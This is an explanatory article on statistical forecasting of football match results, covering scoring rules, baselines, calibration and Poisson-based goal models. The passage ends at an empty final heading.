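# Forecasting association football match results from team features: methods, benchmarks and what predicts outcomes

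## What is being forecast, and why football is hard to predict

A forecast of a football match usually gives the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win, which add up to 1 and must be fixed before kickoff. A forecast of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 makes the home team a clear favourite but still leaves a 40% chance that it will not win. The result is taken after 90 minutes plus stoppage time, so the extra time and penalties that may follow in cup matches do not count. Some models first estimate the probability of each exact score, then add up the probabilities of the scores that give each result.

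### League play and how matches end

Most of the evidence comes from club leagues. *A data- and knowledge-driven framework for developing machine learning models* (Berrar, Lopes and Dubitzky, 2024) describes their usual format. A league has a fixed number of clubs, such as 20 in England's Premier League and 18 in Germany's Bundesliga. Each club plays every other club twice, once at each ground, which makes 380 matches a season in the Premier League and 306 in the Bundesliga. A win earns three points and a draw one. At the end of the season, the bottom clubs drop to the division below (relegation) and the best clubs of that division replace them (promotion).

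Promotion and relegation mean that forecasters must predict results for some clubs with almost no record at their new level. In *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, Pitcan (2026) found that only eight clubs played in all nineteen seasons of Italy's Serie A from 2007–08 to 2025–26.

When each pair of clubs meets once at each ground, strong and weak clubs play at home equally often, so a surplus of home wins over a full season reflects the venue. A few leagues upset this balance by adding a stage in which clubs meet only once. *On the fairness of single round-robin tournaments* (2026) compares three of them. In Hungary and Scotland, the share of home wins in that stage exceeds the share of away wins by around 15 percentage points. In Serbia the gap exceeds 20 points because the better-placed clubs get the extra home match, so part of the apparent home advantage there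 is team strength.

The broadest count of how often each match result occurs comes from *The Open International Soccer Database for Machine Learning*, for which Dubitzky, Lopes and colleagues collected 216,743 matches from 52 leagues. FBref's *League Summary* pages for the Premier League and Spain's La Liga have home and away tables for single recent seasons. *Premier League Scoring Trends*, from the fan site FISO, compares counts from two recent seasons.

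| Competition and period | Matches | Home win | Draw | Away win | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 leagues, 2000–2017 | 216,743 | 45.4% | 27.1% | 27.5% | Dubitzky and colleagues |
| Serie A, 2007–08 to 2025–26 | 7,220 | 44.1% | 26.2% | 29.8% | Pitcan |
| Premier League, 2024–25 | 380 | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% | FISO |
| Premier League, 2025–26 | 380 | 42.6% | 27.4% | 30.0% | FBref |
| La Liga, 2025–26 | 380 | 48.9% | 24.5% | 26.6% | FBref |

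Single seasons should be compared with caution, because the share of home wins over 380 matches has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The difference between the two Premier League seasons therefore means little, and even the six-point gap between Spain and England in 2025–26 is less than two standard errors of the difference. In the longer records of Dubitzky and colleagues, with more than 6,000 matches for each league, the shares were much closer, at 48.1% in Spain and 46.5% in England.

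Some of the change over time is real, though. In Pitcan's Serie A data, the home-win rate fell from 47.5% across 2007–13 to 40.2% across 2023–26, a drop of about four standard errors. *Home advantage is on the wane in the Premier League* (Wright, Smith and Fraser, 2026) reports a decline lasting more than a century in England's top division, from a peak of 65% home wins in 1895 to 42% in February 2026. Draws rose from 12% in 1890 to 32% in 1973 and have since declined, while away wins have risen from 16% in 1901 to 31%. A forecaster who uses outcome frequencies from old seasons will therefore overrate home teams today.

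### Few goals and narrow margins

Football matches have few goals, and most shots don't produce one. Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026) report an average of 2.69 goals per match in *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*, and the 2025–26 Premier League averaged 2.75. Berrar and colleagues say a match typically has 20 to 30 shots, of which 10–15% lead to a goal. FBref's team totals for the 2025–26 Premier League add up to 9,496 shots, or 25 per match, and roughly one in ten went in.

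Because teams score so few goals, most matches are close. Berrar and colleagues report that about 66.2% of matches end level or with a one-goal margin, and that about 73.4% have no more than three goals in total. Dubitzky and colleagues found similar margins, with 27.1% of matches drawn, 39.0% decided by one goal and 20.6% by two. In about two matches out of three, one goal more or fewer could have changed the result. That goal may come from better play, but it may also come from a deflection, a poor refereeing decision or a goalkeeper's mistake, none of which appear in data recorded before kickoff.

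An example shows how much this matters. A team's scoring rate is the mean number of goals that a model predicts it will score in a match. Suppose one team has a scoring rate of 1.9 and its opponent 0.8, and each team's goals independently follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. The better team scores more than twice as many goals on average, a large difference in a professional league, yet it wins only 63% of the time, with 22% draws and 15% defeats. Even a forecaster who knew both rates exactly and picked the better team to win would be wrong in more than one match out of three.

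Luck partly cancels out over a season. If the same team played 38 such matches, its expected total would be about 80 points, with a standard deviation of about 7, compared with about 52 points for an average team. Berrar and colleagues, citing the statisticians Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles, note that it is easier to say which teams will do well in the long run than to forecast a single match reliably.

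### Why draws depend on scoring as well as strength

The probability of a draw depends on how many goals the two teams tend to score, as well as on how evenly matched they are. Draws are less likely when teams score more, because the probability is spread over more scores and a smaller share of it falls on level ones. Under the same Poisson assumption, two equal teams with scoring rates of 1.1 each draw 29.1% of the time. Of this, 0–0 contributes 11.1 percentage points, 1–1 contributes 13.4, 2–2 contributes 4.1, and higher scores make up the rest. If both scoring rates rise to 1.6, the teams are still evenly matched, but the probability of a draw falls to 23.4%, mainly because the probability of 0–0 drops to 4.1%.

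A gap in strength between the teams makes a draw less likely, even when the expected total number of goals stays the same. Two teams expected to score 1.35 goals each draw 25.8% of the time. If the same total of 2.7 goals is split into 1.9 and 0.8, as in the earlier example, they draw 21.5% of the time.

Low-scoring leagues can have many more draws than high-scoring ones. In the data of Dubitzky and colleagues, Morocco's top division averaged 1.92 goals a match and 36.0% of its matches were draws, while the Dutch top division averaged 3.03 goals and had 23.4% draws. Low scoring explains only part of Morocco's high draw rate. If home and away goals followed independent Poisson distributions with that league's average rates, only about 31% of matches would be draws. Something else must account for the rest, perhaps the way teams play when the score is level.

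Forecasters who always pick the most likely result will pick very few draws, although about a quarter of all matches are drawn. Under this simple model, two equal teams that average 1.1 goals each will draw 29.1% of the time, while each team wins 35.4% of the time. A draw between equal teams becomes the most likely result only when both scoring rates fall below about 0.88. Giving a probability for each of the three results avoids the problem, because the forecast can show the chance of a draw rising from 20% to 30% even if a draw is never the most likely result.

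### Features, ratings and odds

A model calculates these probabilities from features, which are quantities known before kickoff, such as points per match or the number of days since a team's last match. Shelopugin and Sirotkin gave one of their models 52 features, including the goals each team had scored and conceded over its last 5, 10, 20 and 30 matches, the venue, and the league in which each team played. Forecasters would most like to use team strength, a team's underlying ability, as a feature, but nobody can observe it directly. The usual substitute is a rating, a number that estimates team strength and goes up or down after each match.

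Fitting a model means choosing its parameters, such as the weight on each feature, so that its probabilities agree as well as possible with matches already played. The model must then be tested on different matches, because it can always fit chance patterns in the ones it has seen. The test matches must also be later ones. If a researcher drew them at random, the model could use results from May to estimate how good a team was the previous October, and the test would overstate its accuracy. Shelopugin and Sirotkin fitted their models on seasons that began before 2021 and tested them on seasons that began in 2021 or later, updating the ratings after every match but keeping the other parameters fixed. Pitcan fitted on all matches before a given date, forecast the next fortnight and then fitted again.

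Bookmakers also publish forecasts, in the form of odds. Decimal odds of 2.00 return two units for every unit staked, including the stake. The inverse of the odds, here 0.50, is only roughly a probability because bookmakers build in a margin. For example, odds of 2.00, 3.50 and 4.00 on the three possible results have inverses of 0.500, 0.286 and 0.250, which add up to 1.036. The excess of 3.6% is the bookmaker margin. Once the forecaster removes it, the resulting probabilities can be compared with a model's.

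### From chance to machine learning

In an early study of football results, Charles Reep and Bernard Benjamin concluded in 1968 that chance dominates the game. I. D. Hill replied in 1974 that results are to some degree predictable. In 1982 Michael Maher published the first lasting model, in which each team's goals depend on its own attack and the opponent's defence. Dixon and Coles corrected its handling of low scores in 1997 and gave recent matches more weight. In 2010 Lars Magnus Hvattum and Halvard Arntzen tested the Elo rating system, which originated in chess, on football. *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (Bunker, Yeung and Fujii, 2024) describes how a growing share of research over roughly the past fifteen years has used machine learning, in which an algorithm learns from data how the features relate to the result. Several of the best entries in a 2017 forecasting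 contest combined older and newer methods by feeding ratings into machine-learning models.

### What data exist

A forecaster's options depend a good deal on the available records, which involve a trade-off between the number of matches covered and the detail on each. The simplest records are results files. Pitcan used files from football-data.co.uk, which for Serie A give the date, clubs, score, shots, shots on target, corners and bookmaker odds for every match. Opening odds from the bookmaker Bet365 go back to 2007–08, and both opening and closing odds from Pinnacle go back to 2012–13. With these files, a researcher can compare a model with the odds on the same matches.

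The Open International Soccer Database covers many leagues but records little about each match. Each record has nine fields covering the season, league, date, teams, goals and match result, with no odds or shots. Dubitzky and colleagues deliberately kept it this simple because a forecaster working on next weekend's matches has less than a week to update the data and refit the model, and for most leagues in the world only the score is freely available in that time. The first version ended in March 2017. For a second contest in 2023, the organisers supplied 302,691 matches in much the same form. Shelopugin and Sirotkin have since published a larger collection of about 1.2 million club matches from 252 leagues in 166 countries.

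Event data record what happened within a match, such as each pass and shot. Most of these records belong to commercial firms, which sell them to clubs, and the free samples are small. One public set from the data company Wyscout, which Bunker and colleagues list, covers 1,941 matches. That is plenty for studying how teams play but rather few for distinguishing between two forecasting methods of nearly equal quality. The European Soccer Database is larger but less detailed, with about 25,000 matches from 2008 to 2016, odds from up to ten bookmakers, and events such as corners and fouls for about 10,000 of the matches.

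Expected goals (xG) is the sum of the estimated chances of scoring from each shot a team took. The website Understat publishes xG for free, though Bunker and colleagues call its calculation method relatively opaque. Historical xG data can also be hard to find. Pitcan found no freely licensed source for Serie A back to 2007 and used shots on target instead.

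## How forecasts are scored, and the naive baselines

A single draw doesn't show that a forecast giving the home team a 60% chance of winning was wrong, so researchers score each forecast against the result and average the scores over many matches.

### Four common scores

Let h, d and a be the forecast probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. Let H be 1 if the home team wins and 0 otherwise, and let D and A do the same for the draw and the away win. The scores for one match are:

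- Accuracy = 1 if the result with the highest probability occurs, and 0 if not
- Brier score = (h − H)² + (d − D)² + (a − A)²
- Log loss = −ln(the probability given to the result that occurred)
- Ranked probability score (RPS) = ½ [(h − H)² + (h + d − H − D)²]

Higher is better for accuracy, and lower is better for the other three. RPS compares running totals. Suppose the forecast is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the match is drawn. The forecast's running totals are 0.6 for a home win and 0.9 for a home win or draw, while the actual totals are 0 and 1. The differences are 0.6 and −0.1, their squares add up to 0.37, and half of that is 0.185. The same forecast would score as follows after each result:

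| Result | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1 | 0.26 | 0.511 | 0.085 |
| Draw | 0 | 0.86 | 1.204 | 0.185 |
| Away win | 0 | 1.26 | 2.303 | 0.585 |

*Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength* (2017) gives a simpler formula for RPS, half the sum of the squared errors on the home win and the away win. In the example, this again gives (0.6² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.185. RPS is therefore the average squared error on two yes-or-no questions, whether the home team wins and whether the away team wins.

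### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is easy to understand, and most machine-learning studies of team sports use it. Bunker and Susnjak (2022), in *The Application of Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Match Results*, reviewed 31 papers on nine sports and found only three that reported RPS. They warn against comparing accuracy between sports with two possible results and sports with three, because a given accuracy is harder to reach with three. Some football studies leave out draws or merge them with another result, which makes their accuracy look better.

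Draws are the main problem with using accuracy to score forecasts of three possible results. A draw is seldom the most likely result, so a forecaster who always picks the likeliest one gets nearly every drawn match wrong. If 26% of matches are drawn, someone who never picks a draw can't exceed 74% accuracy, however much they know about the teams. Accuracy also ignores how confident a forecast was. Home-win probabilities of 0.40 and 0.90 count the same if a home win is the most likely result in both forecasts.

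The most accurate model may not give the best probabilities. Tsokos, Narayanan and colleagues (2018) compared several models on league matches from around the world in *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches*. The most accurate picked 49.0% of results correctly and had an RPS of 0.2081, while the model with the lowest RPS, 0.2073, picked 48.3%. Both gaps are within about one standard error (0.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.0025 for RPS), so neither measure gives a clear winner.

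### The dispute over RPS

RPS became popular in football largely because of *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules for assessing probabilistic football forecasting* (Constantinou and Fenton, 2012), which argued that a score should account for the order of the results. A home win is closer to a draw than to an away win, because if the home team leads by one goal, the away team needs one goal to draw and two to win.

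Constantinou and Fenton illustrated this with pairs of made-up forecasts. In one pair, the forecasts are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and the home team wins. Both have a Brier score of 0.26 and a log loss of 0.511. But RPS is 0.085 for the forecast that put more of the remaining probability on the draw and 0.125 for the other, which is the order they wanted. None of the scores used in the nine earlier football studies they reviewed ranked all of their pairs correctly by this standard.

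In Constantinou and Fenton's most contentious pair, the forecast they preferred gives a lower probability to the actual result. The version quoted in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (Wheatcroft, 2019) has forecasts of (0.57, 0.33, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), and the home team wins again. Constantinou and Fenton preferred the 0.57 forecast because it would better serve a gambler betting that the home team won't lose. That forecast also has the better RPS, at 0.097 against 0.100, but the 0.60 forecast has the better log loss.

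Wheatcroft replied that one result can't show which forecast was better. Suppose a home win has a 90% chance and a draw 10%. A forecast of exactly those probabilities is the best possible, yet a forecast of a certain home win will get a better score nine times out of ten. A gambler who wants to bet against an away win should score that yes-or-no forecast separately. Wheatcroft also noted that even if a home win were certain, the 0.57 forecast would still have the better RPS because of the probability it gave to a draw that could not happen.

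Wheatcroft argues that a score should depend only on the probability given to the result that occurred, because that result reveals almost nothing about the chances of the other two. Log loss works this way, but the Brier score and RPS do not. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the example of an imaginary match in which Brazil beat Ghana. A forecast that gave Brazil 50% gets a better Brier score than one that gave them 55%, because of how each divided the remaining probability between a draw and a Ghana win.

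The choice of score matters less in practice than these examples suggest, because all three scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster who gives the true probabilities gets the best average score in the long run. The scores can still rank two imperfect forecasters differently, and it may take more matches to identify the better one with some scores than with others.

Wheatcroft tested how quickly log loss, the Brier score and the ranked probability score (RPS) identify the better of two forecasts. He took probabilities from bookmaker odds on English matches, treated them as the truth and drew random results from them. He then paired each true forecast with a different one and counted how often each score rated the true set better. When the forecasts differed only slightly, log loss did best, followed by the Brier score and then RPS. With larger differences, log loss usually still did best,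 and the Brier score and RPS were about equal.

This is good evidence for log loss, but the set-up favours it. When one of two forecasters gives the true probabilities, comparing their log losses amounts to a likelihood-ratio test, which in theory is the most powerful way to tell them apart. Real forecasters' probabilities are all somewhat wrong, and Wheatcroft did not establish which kinds of error each score penalises only lightly.

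Hubáček, Šourek and Železný (2018), in *Learning to predict soccer results from relational data with gradient boosted trees*, raised another objection. They took RPS to assume that the probabilities rise or fall steadily from home win to draw to away win. But the draw was the least likely result in about 30% of matches according to their best model, and in about 25% according to bookmaker odds. They also built a model that respected the order of the results. Its probabilities always rose or fell steadily, and it did worse.

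They were right about the probabilities, but RPS assumes only that the results are ordered, not that their probabilities are. As Tsokos and colleagues note, RPS is strictly proper, so the true probabilities have the best expected score whatever their pattern. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38. Forecasting those numbers gives an expected RPS of 0.2356, while an ordered forecast of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34 gives a worse 0.2377.

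Researchers can report both log loss and RPS, as *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) does, to avoid relying on one side of the dispute. The theoretical case for log loss is stronger, but RPS remains useful because so many football studies report it.

### What a forecaster can score without knowing the teams

A score means little without a naive baseline to compare it with. The simplest baseline gives each result a probability of one third. Its RPS is 0.278 after a home or away win and 0.111 after a draw, for an average of 0.236 if a quarter of matches are drawn.

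A better baseline uses the frequency of each result in earlier seasons as its forecast probability. If 45% of matches are home wins, 26% draws and 29% away wins, the expected RPS is ½ (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.29 × 0.71), or about 0.227. Always picking the home team has the same accuracy, 45%, but giving that pick a probability of 1 results in a much worse RPS of 0.42. The log loss is infinite because draws and away wins are assigned zero probability.

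Picking the team higher in the table uses a little information about the teams. For a fair comparison, this rule also needs probabilities. These can come from past results, counted separately for matches where the higher team was at home and where it was away. Suppose that when the higher team is at home, the chance of a home win rises by x and the chance of an away win falls by x, and that the reverse happens when it is away. If draws stay at 26% and the higher team is at home half the time, the rule is right in 37% of matches plus x, so it beats always picking the home team only if x is more than 8 percentage points. The RPS of the matching probabilities is 0.227 − x², with x as a fraction. The table below assumes an x of 10 points for illustration, not as a measured value.

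| Baseline, with 45% home wins, 26% draws and 29% away wins | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 33% (random pick) | 0.667 | 1.099 | 0.234 |
| Long-run frequencies | 45% | 0.646 | 1.069 | 0.227 |
| Home win with certainty | 45% | 1.100 | infinite | 0.420 |
| Frequencies by which team is higher in the table (x = 10 points) | 47% | 0.626 | 1.040 | 0.217 |

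Good models score only slightly better than naive baselines. Tsokos and colleagues' baseline, which used only which team played at home, had an RPS of 0.2242 and an accuracy of 44.7%. Their other models had an RPS between 0.2073 and 0.2114. A typical model's RPS of 0.21 is only 0.017 below the score from long-run frequencies, and the differences between methods are in the third decimal place.

The range is narrow because much of each result is chance. For two equal teams with scoring rates of 1.1 each, even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have an expected RPS of 0.229. For the uneven pair with scoring rates of 1.9 and 0.8, it would be 0.180. No method can get an average RPS near zero, and forecasts will score worse in a league with many even matches than in one with a few dominant clubs.

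For this reason, RPS values from different leagues are not directly comparable. Hubáček and colleagues used each league's result frequencies from the previous season as a baseline. This baseline scored 0.195 in Algeria's top division, better than the 0.200 their best model scored in the Premier League. But the Premier League baseline scored 0.228, so the model improved on it by 0.028. In England's fourth tier, the model improved on the baseline by only 0.006, from 0.230 to 0.224.

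### Keeping later information out of the test

Cross-validation, the usual way to test machine-learning models, shuffles the matches before splitting them into fitting and test sets, so a model can be tested on matches played before some of those it was fitted to. Bunker and colleagues cite a study that used cross-validation and reported 99.56% accuracy, while most studies that predict a win, draw or loss report between 45% and 55%. They regard accuracy that high as a sign that later matches were used to predict earlier ones.

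Match statistics can leak information too. Results files often list a match's shots and corners in the same row as its teams and odds, so it is easy to use them as features by mistake, even though they are known only after the match has been played. The forecaster should instead average each team's statistics over its previous matches. A season average that includes the match itself, or any later match, also leaks information, though less.

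Tsokos and colleagues avoided this by repeating a realistic forecast 17 times. For nearly every year in their data, they fitted each model on matches before 1 April and tested it on matches in the following week. They then combined the yearly scores, giving more weight to the more precise ones. But these scores only show how well the models do in spring, when the league table already contains most of a season's results.

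The same care applies to a model's settings. Csurilla and Csató (2026), in *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, took a weighted average of forecasts from two sources and chose the weights using only seasons before the one being forecast. Choosing the weights that worked best on the test matches would have made the method look more accurate than it was.

### Calibration

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. To check this, researchers group forecasts with similar probabilities and compare the average forecast in each group with how often the event occurred. Csurilla and Csató did so for home wins in 600 Champions League and Europa League matches, using the equally weighted average of their two sources:

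| Forecast chance of a home win | Matches | Average forecast | Actual home wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 55 | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| 20–40% | 172 | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| 40–60% | 210 | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| 60–80% | 132 | 69.5% | 72.0% |
| 80% or more | 31 | 85.6% | 93.5% |

Home teams won more often than forecast in every group. Overall, the forecasts implied about 281 home wins, but there were 306, a gap of roughly 2.2 standard errors. The bias is probably real, but most groups are too small to show where it is worst.

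Forecasts can be well calibrated without distinguishing strong teams from weak ones. For example, giving every home team a 45% chance of winning is well calibrated if 45% of home teams win. RPS, log loss and the Brier score reward both calibration and the ability to tell matches apart.

### How many matches a comparison needs

To compare two methods, a researcher should score both on the same matches, so that surprising results affect both. The researcher subtracts one method's score from the other's in each match, then calculates the average difference and its standard error. This paired comparison works best when the two methods give similar forecasts, because most of the effect of luck on their scores then cancels out.

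Csurilla and Csató compared forecasts based on Elo ratings with forecasts that used squad value, the estimated transfer value of a club's players. We can use their standard errors at 600 matches to calculate how many matches are needed to detect an RPS difference of 0.002. The number is about (2.8 × s / 0.002)², where s is the standard deviation of the difference in a single match. With that many matches, the usual 5% significance test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

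| Elo ratings alone compared with | RPS difference found | Standard error | Matches needed to detect 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model using Elo and squad value | 0.0019 | 0.00075 | about 660 |
| Average of separate Elo and squad-value forecasts | 0.0030 | 0.00148 | about 2,600 |
| Squad value alone | 0.0020 | 0.00297 | about 10,400 |

The differences in the first and last rows are almost the same, but only the first is statistically significant. The number of matches needed ranges from less than two 380-match seasons to about 27. These figures are rough because they come from European cups, where teams are often less evenly matched than in a league, and leave out the uncertainty from fitting the models. If the methods were tested on different matches, each would need tens of thousands. The 206 matches of the 2017 forecasting contest were too few to separate methods that perform this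 similarly.

### Scores with the same name but different formulas

Papers vary in how they calculate these scores. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (2026) uses the formulas given above. Csurilla and Csató divide the Brier score by three, while *Who has the best probabilities?* halves it and reverses its sign, so higher is better. Wheatcroft uses base-2 logarithms and does not halve RPS. Shelopugin and Sirotkin treat the three results as separate yes-or-no forecasts and average their log losses, so the probabilities of the results that didn't occur also affect the score.

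The table applies each version to the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) followed by a draw, and to the equal-probability baseline, assuming 26% draws.

| Version | Example forecast | Equal probabilities | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, summed | 0.860 | 0.667 | *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework*, Shelopugin and Sirotkin, Wheatcroft |
| Brier score, divided by three | 0.287 | 0.222 | Csurilla and Csató |
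| Brier score, halved and negative | −0.430 | −0.333 | *Who has the best probabilities?* |
| Log loss, natural logarithm | 1.204 | 1.099 | *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework*, Csurilla and Csató |
| Log loss, base 2 | 1.737 | 1.585 | Wheatcroft |
| Log loss, average of three yes-or-no forecasts | 0.742 | 0.637 | Shelopugin and Sirotkin |
| RPS, halved | 0.185 | 0.234 | Tsokos and colleagues, Hubáček and colleagues |
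| RPS, not halved | 0.370 | 0.469 | Wheatcroft |

A log loss of 0.65 would be very good under the usual definition, but under Shelopugin and Sirotkin's definition it is worse than the score from giving all three results the same probability.

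## Models of the goals each team scores

Many models forecast each team's goals first, because a score holds more information than a result. A 4–0 home win is better evidence that the home team is strong than a 1–0 home win. *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength*, by Christophe Ley and colleagues, compared ten models on 3,300 Premier League matches from 2008–09 to 2017–18. The best model of goals had an RPS of 0.1953, against 0.1985 for the best model that used only results. Weighting big wins more heavily in the results-only models made them slightly worse, with an RPS of 0.2000 or above.

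### Maher's model

Maher (1982), in *Modelling association football scores*, gave each team an attack parameter and a defence parameter. In the form now usual, these determine the two scoring rates:

- ln(home scoring rate) = c + h + home team's attack − away team's defence
- ln(away scoring rate) = c + away team's attack − home team's defence

Here c sets the league's general level of scoring and h is the home term. The logarithms keep the scoring rates positive and make the effects multiply, so adding 0.1 to a team's attack raises its scoring rate by about 10% against any opponent.

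Suppose c and h are both 0.20. The home team has an attack of 0.15 and a defence of 0.05, and the away team has an attack of −0.05 and a defence of 0.08. The home total is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.47, which gives a scoring rate of 1.6 goals. The away total is 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.10, which gives 1.1 goals.

Forecasters estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded scores most probable. The total goals the fitted model predicts for each team then equal the total that team scored. The estimates also account for opponents, so if two teams both scored 60 goals, the one that faced better defences gets the higher attack parameter.

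Researchers before Maher had rejected the Poisson distribution for football scores in favour of the negative binomial, which has a wider spread. Their data mixed strong and weak teams, and goals pooled from such teams vary more than a single Poisson distribution allows, even if each team's own goals follow one. Once Maher allowed for each team's attack and defence, independent Poisson distributions described the scores reasonably well, with some small systematic errors.

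### From scoring rates to match results

If a team has a scoring rate of λ, the Poisson probability that it scores k goals is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. With a rate of 1.6, the home team fails to score 20.2% of the time. With a rate of 1.1, the away team fails to score 33.3% of the time. Because the model treats the two as independent, the probability of 0–0 is 0.202 × 0.333, or 6.7%. The same multiplication gives every other score:

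| Home goals | Away 0 | Away 1 | Away 2 | Away 3 | Away 4+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10.8% | 11.8% | 6.5% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 9.5% | 5.2% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 4+ | 2.6% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Scores below the diagonal are home wins, those on it are draws and those above it are away wins. Their probabilities add up to 49.0%, 24.9% and 26.2%, with a little rounding error. The bottom-right cell mixes all three results, so an exact sum needs a larger table. Shelopugin and Sirotkin use 0 to 14 goals for each team. The Skellam distribution, which describes the difference between two independent Poisson counts, gives the same probabilities without a table.

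### Giving old matches less weight

Maher's parameters are fixed, but teams change as they buy and sell players, replace managers and lose people to injury. In *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market*, Dixon and Coles (1997) made two changes to Maher's model and fitted it to English league and cup matches from 1992 to 1995 to look for profitable bets. The simpler change, which may also be the more useful, was to give older matches less weight. Each match's weight in the likelihood is e^(−ξt), where t is the match's age and ξ is the rate of decay.

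With a decay of 0.002 per day, a match loses half its weight in about 347 days and has 23% of its original weight after two years. For a team that plays 38 league matches a year, the weights add up to the equivalent of at most about 52 full-weight matches, however far back the data go. With a faster decay, the estimates reflect real changes in a team's strength sooner, but luck affects them more because they rely on fewer matches.

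You can't use maximum likelihood to choose the decay, because smaller weights always bring the weighted log-likelihood closer to zero, its highest possible value. Maximizing it would mean ignoring every match. Dixon and Coles instead chose the decay that gave the best forecasts of home wins, draws and away wins. Later work did much the same, including *Sport prediction market modeling with portfolio optimization* (Hubáček, 2024) and *A Bivariate Weibull Count Model for Forecasting Association Football Scores* (Boshnakov, Kharrat and McHale, 2016).

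| Study | Matches | Best decay | Time to lose half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Coles | English, 1992–1995 | 0.0065 per half-week | 373 days |
| Ley and colleagues, two best models | Premier League, 2008–2018 | – | 360 and 390 days |
| Hubáček | Leagues worldwide, before July 2010 | 0.002 per day | 347 days |
| Boshnakov and colleagues | Premier League, 2006–2016 | 0.002 per half-week | 1,213 days |

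The last two decays have the same value but different units, so one half-life is three and a half times the other, although Hubáček treats them as the same. Boshnakov and colleagues also used their model to forecast whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals, which may favour a longer half-life. The total they maximised changed by only about one unit, out of 316, as the decay went from zero to 0.008. A half-life of about a year is a reasonable default, but its exact length matters little.

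### Strengths that move over time

Giving older matches less weight reduces their influence on the estimates, but the model still assumes that a team's strength is constant. Other models represent changes in strength directly. In a random-walk model, a team's attacking strength this week equals last week's plus a small random change, whose typical size is estimated from the data. An autoregressive model also pulls the strength back towards a long-run level.

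Many of these models are Bayesian. They start from a range of plausible strengths for each team, revise it after every match and track the remaining uncertainty. A hierarchical version also assumes that all teams' strengths come from one common distribution. This draws extreme estimates towards the average, most of all for teams with few matches, so a promoted club that wins its first three games isn't immediately rated among the best teams.

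Hubáček traces models with changing team strengths from Rue and Salvesen (2000), who linked strengths between successive rounds, to Koopman and Lit (2015), who let them vary in a bivariate Poisson model. *Dynamic modelling and prediction of English football league matches for betting* (Crowder, Dixon and colleagues, 2002) applied this approach to all 92 English league clubs over 1992–1997. By Hubáček's account, it improved on Dixon and Coles's model and needed less computation than Rue and Salvesen's. But there is little evidence that modelling changes in strength predicts results better than simply giving recent matches more weight. Owen, for example, didn't compare the random-walk model of 2011 with weighting.

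### One strength per team instead of two

Ley and colleagues simplified Maher's model by giving each team a single strength, r, instead of separate attack and defence parameters. The home scoring rate is exp(c + r_home + h − r_away), and the away rate is exp(c + r_away − r_home − h). A 20-team league then has 20 team parameters instead of 40.

With independent Poisson goals, the simpler model did slightly better, with an RPS of 0.1954 against 0.1961 for the model with separate attack and defence. It also did slightly better on 4,268 national-team matches, at 0.1653 against 0.1656. These differences are small, Ley and colleagues gave no standard errors, and they picked each model's half-life on the same matches they used to compare the models. Still, the extra parameters brought no visible gain in this test.

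This simplification fixes the product of the two scoring rates at exp(2c) for every match, because the strengths and the home term cancel. If one team's rate rises by 10%, its opponent's must fall by about 9%. The model therefore can't represent the difference between a match of two attacking teams and a match of two cautious ones. In the example, the product is 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76, so any two teams that are evenly matched once the home term is included have rates of 1.33 each and draw 26.1% of the time.

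### Correcting the low scores

The other change that Dixon and Coles made concerns how the two teams' goals depend on each other. They found that 0–0 and 1–1 occurred more often than independence implies, so they multiplied the probabilities of four scores by a correction factor. If the scoring rates are λ for the home team and μ for the away team, and ρ is the dependence parameter, the factors are:

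- 0–0: 1 − λμρ
- 1–0: 1 + μρ
- 0–1: 1 + λρ
- 1–1: 1 − ρ

A negative ρ makes the two draws more likely. Shelopugin and Sirotkin estimated it at −0.060, which changes the example match as follows:

| | Independent | Factor | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 6.7% | 1.106 | 7.4% |
| 1–0 | 10.8% | 0.934 | 10.0% |
| 0–1 | 7.4% | 0.904 | 6.7% |
| 1–1 | 11.8% | 1.060 | 12.5% |
| Home win | 49.0% | | 48.2% |
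| Draw | 24.9% | | 26.3% |
| Away win | 26.2% | | 25.4% |

The probability of each of the four scores changes by 0.7 percentage points, with two rising and two falling. This changes how likely the two teams' goal counts are to occur together, but each team's scoring rate and its chance of scoring any given number of goals stay the same.

Even with the correction, a team's chance of scoring at least two goals doesn't depend on how many its opponent scores, as *On the dependence in football match outcomes* (2021) points out. *Predicting Qualification Thresholds in the UEFA Champions League and Europa League* (2025) notes that recent Champions League seasons had fewer draws than independence implies, so ρ needs the opposite sign there.

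### Other ways to link the goals

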